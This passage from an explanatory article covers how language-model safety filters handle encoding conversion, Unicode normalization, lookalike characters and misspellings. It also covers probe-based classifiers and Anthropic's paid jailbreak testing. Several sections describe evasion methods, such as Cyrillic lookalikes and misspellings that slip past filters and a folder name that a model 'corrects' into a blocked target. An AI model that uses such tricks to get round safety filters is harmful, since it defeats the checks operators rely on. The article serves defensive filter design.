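With r = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 63%. Repeating an input does not help an attacker against best-fit mapping, because the same code page always gives the same result. A service that uses a language model therefore has a reason to limit repeated attempts, although such a limit would not protect a Windows program against best-fit mapping.

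A developer can get exact guarantees about anything ordinary code can test, such as which characters a message contains or which file a program opens. The best available guarantee about how the model interprets free text is an error rate measured on a specified kind of traffic.

### Refusing the conversion or the characters

The simplest rule for character sets is to refuse any conversion that would lose information. Under WHATWG's *Encoding*, the character-set standard that web browsers follow, the encoder returns an error for most characters that an older encoding lacks, instead of looking for a substitute. Python's converters also stop with an error by default, according to a comment that Artoria2e5 (2016) quotes on Python's issue tracker.

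In the web standard, the result of an error depends on the encoder's mode. The "fatal" mode returns the error and stops. The "html" mode writes the character's number instead, because web forms on older pages must always produce some output. On a page that uses code page 1252, an infinity sign becomes `&#8734;`. The server receives the same text whether the visitor entered ∞ or typed those seven characters, so WHATWG warns of silent data loss. The output also contains an ampersand and a semicolon, which have special meanings in some programs that receive the text, so a check for them has to come after the conversion.

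The standard also keeps one of the dangerous substitutions. Its encoders for Shift_JIS and EUC-JP, two Japanese encodings, turn the yen sign into byte 5C, which their decoders read as a backslash. A third Japanese encoding, ISO-2022-JP, preserves the yen sign by adding bytes that switch to a character set in which 5C means a yen sign, and then switch back. The standard requires new formats to use UTF-8, so they don't need these conversions.

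Refusing lossy conversion keeps a check's result valid, but it does not help the Saturn filter, because "Satrun" reaches the model in UTF-8 with every character unchanged.

Allowing only listed characters, as Douglen recommended for databases, also gives an exact guarantee. It suits a field with a narrow purpose, such as an order number. In a message to a language model, a list of unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation would keep out Cyrillic lookalikes. It would also block legitimate users' messages, including all those in Russian, Greek or Arabic and most in Polish, and it would still let through misspellings such as "Satrun".

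### What normalization reaches

Developers often normalize text before filtering it, so that a filter sees one form of a word instead of many. The best-known method, NFKC, works in three steps, which the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) describes:

1. Replace each character that has a published decomposition by its parts or its ordinary equivalent, and repeat until nothing more can change.
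2. Put any combining marks, such as accents, into a standard order.
3. Join letters and marks into single characters where Unicode has them.

A character with no decomposition and no combining marks stays as it is. The table shows this for characters and a misspelling from earlier sections.

| Text | Code point | After NFKC | A consumer that may read it as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ＂ fullwidth quotation mark | U+FF02 | " | Windows programs on code page 1252, as " |
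| ＜ fullwidth less-than sign | U+FF1C | < | SQL Server with a narrow column, as < |
| ʼ modifier apostrophe | U+02BC | unchanged | SQL Server with a narrow parameter, as ' |
| soft hyphen | U+00AD | unchanged | PHP-CGI on Chinese and Japanese systems, as - |
| ¥ yen sign | U+00A5 | unchanged | Windows programs on code page 932, as \ |
| ‐ Unicode hyphen | U+2010 | unchanged | Windows programs on code page 1252, as - |
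| а Cyrillic letter | U+0430 | unchanged | language models, as Latin a |
| youneg | ASCII letters | unchanged | language models, as "young" |

NFKC changes only the two fullwidth characters in the table, because the others have no decomposition. The Unicode Consortium's code chart lists the ordinary quotation mark as the equivalent of U+FF02, and Compart's character reference lists the less-than sign for U+FF1C. None of the four Unicode normalization forms changes the misspelled word, because they all leave ASCII text as it is.

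The four unchanged rows for Windows and SQL Server show that normalizing before a check is not enough if the normalization differs from the later conversion. Let n be the normalization that a filter applies before testing for D. To catch every dangerous string, n must satisfy this condition for all inputs:

if f(x) ∈ D, then n(x) ∈ D.

On a Japanese system, NFKC fails it for the soft hyphen, so a filter looking for a hyphen finds none.

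Catching lookalikes from other alphabets takes an additional table. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested this on a detector of AI-written English text. When lookalikes replaced a fifth of the characters, 41% of the machine-written samples escaped detection. NFKC left the figure at 41%, while a table that mapped common lookalikes to Latin letters cut it to 2%. The table covered the kind of substitution the researchers had made, so samples with rarer lookalikes might escape detection more often.

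*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of another detector of AI-written text, goes further. Its preprocessing maps Cyrillic, Greek and other lookalikes to plain letters, converts typographic quotation marks and dashes to ASCII, strips accents and other combining marks, and deletes all of Unicode's invisible format characters, including the soft hyphen. Deleting the soft hyphen from the text a filter checks would not protect PHP-CGI, which would still receive a hyphen in its place.

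The study also found that normalizing text helps when the detector is in use, but normalizing its training data as well removes the altered examples it could have learned from. The final detector therefore trains on raw text and normalizes text only when in use.

### The cost of normalizing other languages

Each of these steps can damage text in some language. Stripping accents turns the Polish *sąd*, a court, into *sad*, an orchard. A table that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones turns the Russian *сор*, meaning litter, into the English word "cop". Deleting format characters removes the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that standard Persian spelling uses inside many words.

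A filter could limit the damage by mapping lookalikes only in words that mix alphabets. This would leave the Russian word unchanged, but it would also leave unchanged an English word written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes.

NFKC can change the meaning of text even in English and mathematics. It turns 2⁹, which is 512, into 29. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to changing a text to lowercase, which is useful for matching but can remove a distinction that matters. Joining two normalized strings can also produce a string that isn't normalized. For example, if the first ends in *a* and the second begins with a combining circumflex, NFKC would combine those two characters into *â*. A system that processes text in pieces therefore needs to normalize again after joining them.

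Lookalike characters often get into text without any intent to deceive. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes how developers prepared transcripts for speech recognition in Kikuyu, which has the vowels ĩ and ũ. The transcripts contained visually similar or separately encoded forms of these letters that had come from keyboards, exported files and encoding conversions. The developers kept the vowels, mapped other characters only when the intended letter was clear, and discarded any line where they would have had to guess.

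Discarding a doubtful line is reasonable for training data, because other lines are usually available. In a live service, the same rule would reject a message from a Kikuyu speaker whose keyboard produced the wrong code point.

A developer must also decide whether to normalize only the filter's copy of a message or the model's copy too. Normalizing only the filter's copy keeps the user's text intact for the model, but the filter and the model still receive different strings. If both copies are normalized, the filter and the model start with the same string, but the model may be unable to answer a question about an accent or superscript that normalization removed.

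*Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes a filter that takes normalization to an extreme by translating every non-English message into English before classifying it. One English classifier can then cover many languages, but the translator is another learned model that can make its own errors. If it mistranslates a misspelled Polish word that the protected model would interpret correctly, the filter classifies the wrong request.

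### Filters that draw on the model's own reading

Altered text can weaken a filter model more than it weakens the model the filter protects. A filter that reads at least as well as the protected model would reduce this gap. One way to build such a filter is to use a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether a message is malicious from the protected model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes while reading the message).

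David and colleagues tested whether probes tolerate typing errors as well as the models do. They first compared how three models responded to 100 correctly typed prompts and to versions with errors, some with far more errors than people normally make. Another language model compared 594 pairs of replies and judged that the models had understood the same request in 94.6% of the pairs, but that the replies matched in substance in only 76.6%.

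They then tested a probe on Llama 3.1 that read the hidden state at the end of the user's message. The test messages contained about three changed characters each. The table shows the share of malicious messages that each of three versions of the probe detected when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms.

| Version of the probe | Correctly typed | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.4% | 85.4% |
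| Trained on messages with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Read after an added passage | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The third version relies on the effect of an error fading over later tokens. An error changes the hidden state sharply at the affected token, but less than 15% of the change remains about ten tokens later. The researchers therefore added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message and placed the probe at its end. The system then discards the passage, and the model answers the original message. The extra step added less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

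Training on errors helps less than adding the passage, perhaps because only training requires developers to guess which errors will occur. Probes that combined information from the whole message also lost at most half a percentage point on these errors, but lost more when errors were frequent throughout the text.

These results come from messages that resemble the training data. The researchers also trained probes with one dataset left out and tested them on that dataset. On seven datasets with both harmless and malicious messages, the standard probe detected 38.9% of the malicious ones at a 1% false alarm rate, and the added passage raised this to 47.2%. These messages contained no added errors, so unfamiliar kinds of requests hurt detection much more than a few typing mistakes did.

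Normalizing text first can improve a separate filter model. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a safety classifier for Polish, applied six kinds of alteration to 520 harmful prompts. On average, the alterations changed 8.7% of the classifier's decisions. Normalization reduced this to 3.0%, and to zero for lookalike characters. *Baszta* describes the test as partly a closed loop, because the normalization reversed alterations that its developers had made themselves. They chose not to restore missing Polish accents, because the original word is not always recoverable, and accepted that 2.6% of decisions changed when accents were missing.

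Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has combined a probe with a separate filter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that works in three steps:

1. A probe follows the model's hidden states while it reads the request and writes the reply.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate filter model examines the request and the reply together. This happened in about 5.5% of exchanges.
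3. The system combines the two scores and decides whether to stop the reply.

Checking the model's reply as well as the user's text can help a separate filter deal with altered spellings. The model may write the intended word in its plain form when it replies, which reveals how it interpreted the user's spelling.

The company paid people to look for ways past this system and three others, using eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious weakness if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of them.

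| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Computing cost compared with the oldest system | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

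The large fall in cost matters because a company is more likely to run a cheap filter on every message. The evidence on security is encouraging but rests on few events. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered about four serious weaknesses, so finding only one could partly be luck. The results support using the model's hidden states in a filter, but Cunningham and colleagues did not measure misspellings and lookalikes separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reading altered text better.

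### False alarms

A filter's detection rate is of little use without its rate of false alarms. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is malicious and a filter detects 97.4% of these at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million messages, it catches 974 of the 1,000 malicious ones and wrongly flags

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

harmless ones, about ten for each correct alarm. If the service refused every flagged message, most of the people it turned away would have done nothing wrong. Passing flagged messages to a more accurate filter, as Anthropic's system does, reduces this problem.

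The rate also depends on who is writing. The detector that Creanga and Dinu tested labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written. Raising the threshold removed these false alarms, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of the machine-written texts. It seemed to respond to formal language as much as to any feature specific to machine-written text.

The share of acceptable text that the Polish classifier flagged varied widely with its thresholds and the text it was tested on. Its developers first chose thresholds using a benchmark in which every prompt was harmful, and the classifier then flagged all safe text as well. With thresholds chosen on a mixture of safe and harmful text, the rate on safe text fell to 5.5%. But it was 85.5% on forum posts that moderators had left online, many of which contained swearing. A company that looked only at the 5.5% figure could badly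 underestimate how much of its users' acceptable text the classifier would flag.

Languages other than English often need their own filters. On Polish posts from a cyberbullying test, *Baszta* reports an F1 score of 0.669 for its own classifier and 0.262 for Qwen3Guard, a multilingual filter. F1 combines the share of harmful posts found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Qwen3Guard scored higher on harmful requests translated into Polish, with 0.766 against 0.562 for the Polish classifier. A developer therefore has to test a filter on the language and the kind of message it will receive.

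If 40% of messages contain errors, a rule that treats unusual spelling as suspicious would mostly flag ordinary users, including people who are still learning the language or who type on a keyboard made for another one, although it would be the easiest way to catch disguised requests. Checking for words that mix alphabets is narrower and affects fewer people. It still flags some legitimate text, such as a brand name in Latin letters with a Russian ending, so it is better used to send messages for closer examination than to refuse them.

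### When the model writes the plain form into a command

Many language models can use tools by writing a tool call, a short instruction that names a program and the values to give it. Other software then carries out the call. If the model corrects a word while writing the call, it is literally a converter.

For example, an office assistant can open folders, and a filter refuses any message containing the word "admin". A user asks for the folder `аdmin`, spelled with a Cyrillic а. The filter accepts the message, and the model may write a call that opens `admin`, with a Latin a. If it does, the string the filter checked can be compared with the string in the call, as on Windows.

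The model is still a less predictable converter than a code page. It might copy the Cyrillic letter in one conversation and replace it in another. But the developer no longer needs to predict the change, because the result is available before anything happens. Let a be the folder name in the tool call and F the set of folders that the user may not open. The check is then

a ∉ F,

and ordinary code can test it exactly. It works equally well for a lookalike, a misspelling or a request in another language, since all of them have to end in a folder name that the tool accepts.

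The check has to come after the last conversion, but the tool may convert the text again. If the model writes a fullwidth quotation mark into a command for a Windows program that reads its command line through an ANSI function, best-fit mapping can still split the argument. The developer then also needs either one of the fixes for Windows programs or a tool that accepts a folder's ID number instead of its name.

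Correcting spelling can also cause harm without an attacker. If a user has folders named `avejas` and `abejas` and asks the assistant to delete the first, a model that corrects the word will delete the second. The user may have permission to delete both, so a permission check would not stop the mistake. The assistant can prevent it by showing the exact name from the tool call and asking the user to confirm it, although people who confirm many such requests may stop reading them.

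Checking actions causes honest users little trouble, because it does not depend on their language or spelling. However, it works only when the danger is visible in the action. A rule can test a folder name, a payment or the recipient of an email, but a reply that explains something dangerous involves no tool call, so a filter has to judge its content.

The company with the unreleased product is in a better position, because the secret is in its own documents. It can deny the assistant access to every file about Saturn and keep those files out of the model's training data. Even if the assistant then understands that "Satrun" means Saturn, it has no release date to give.
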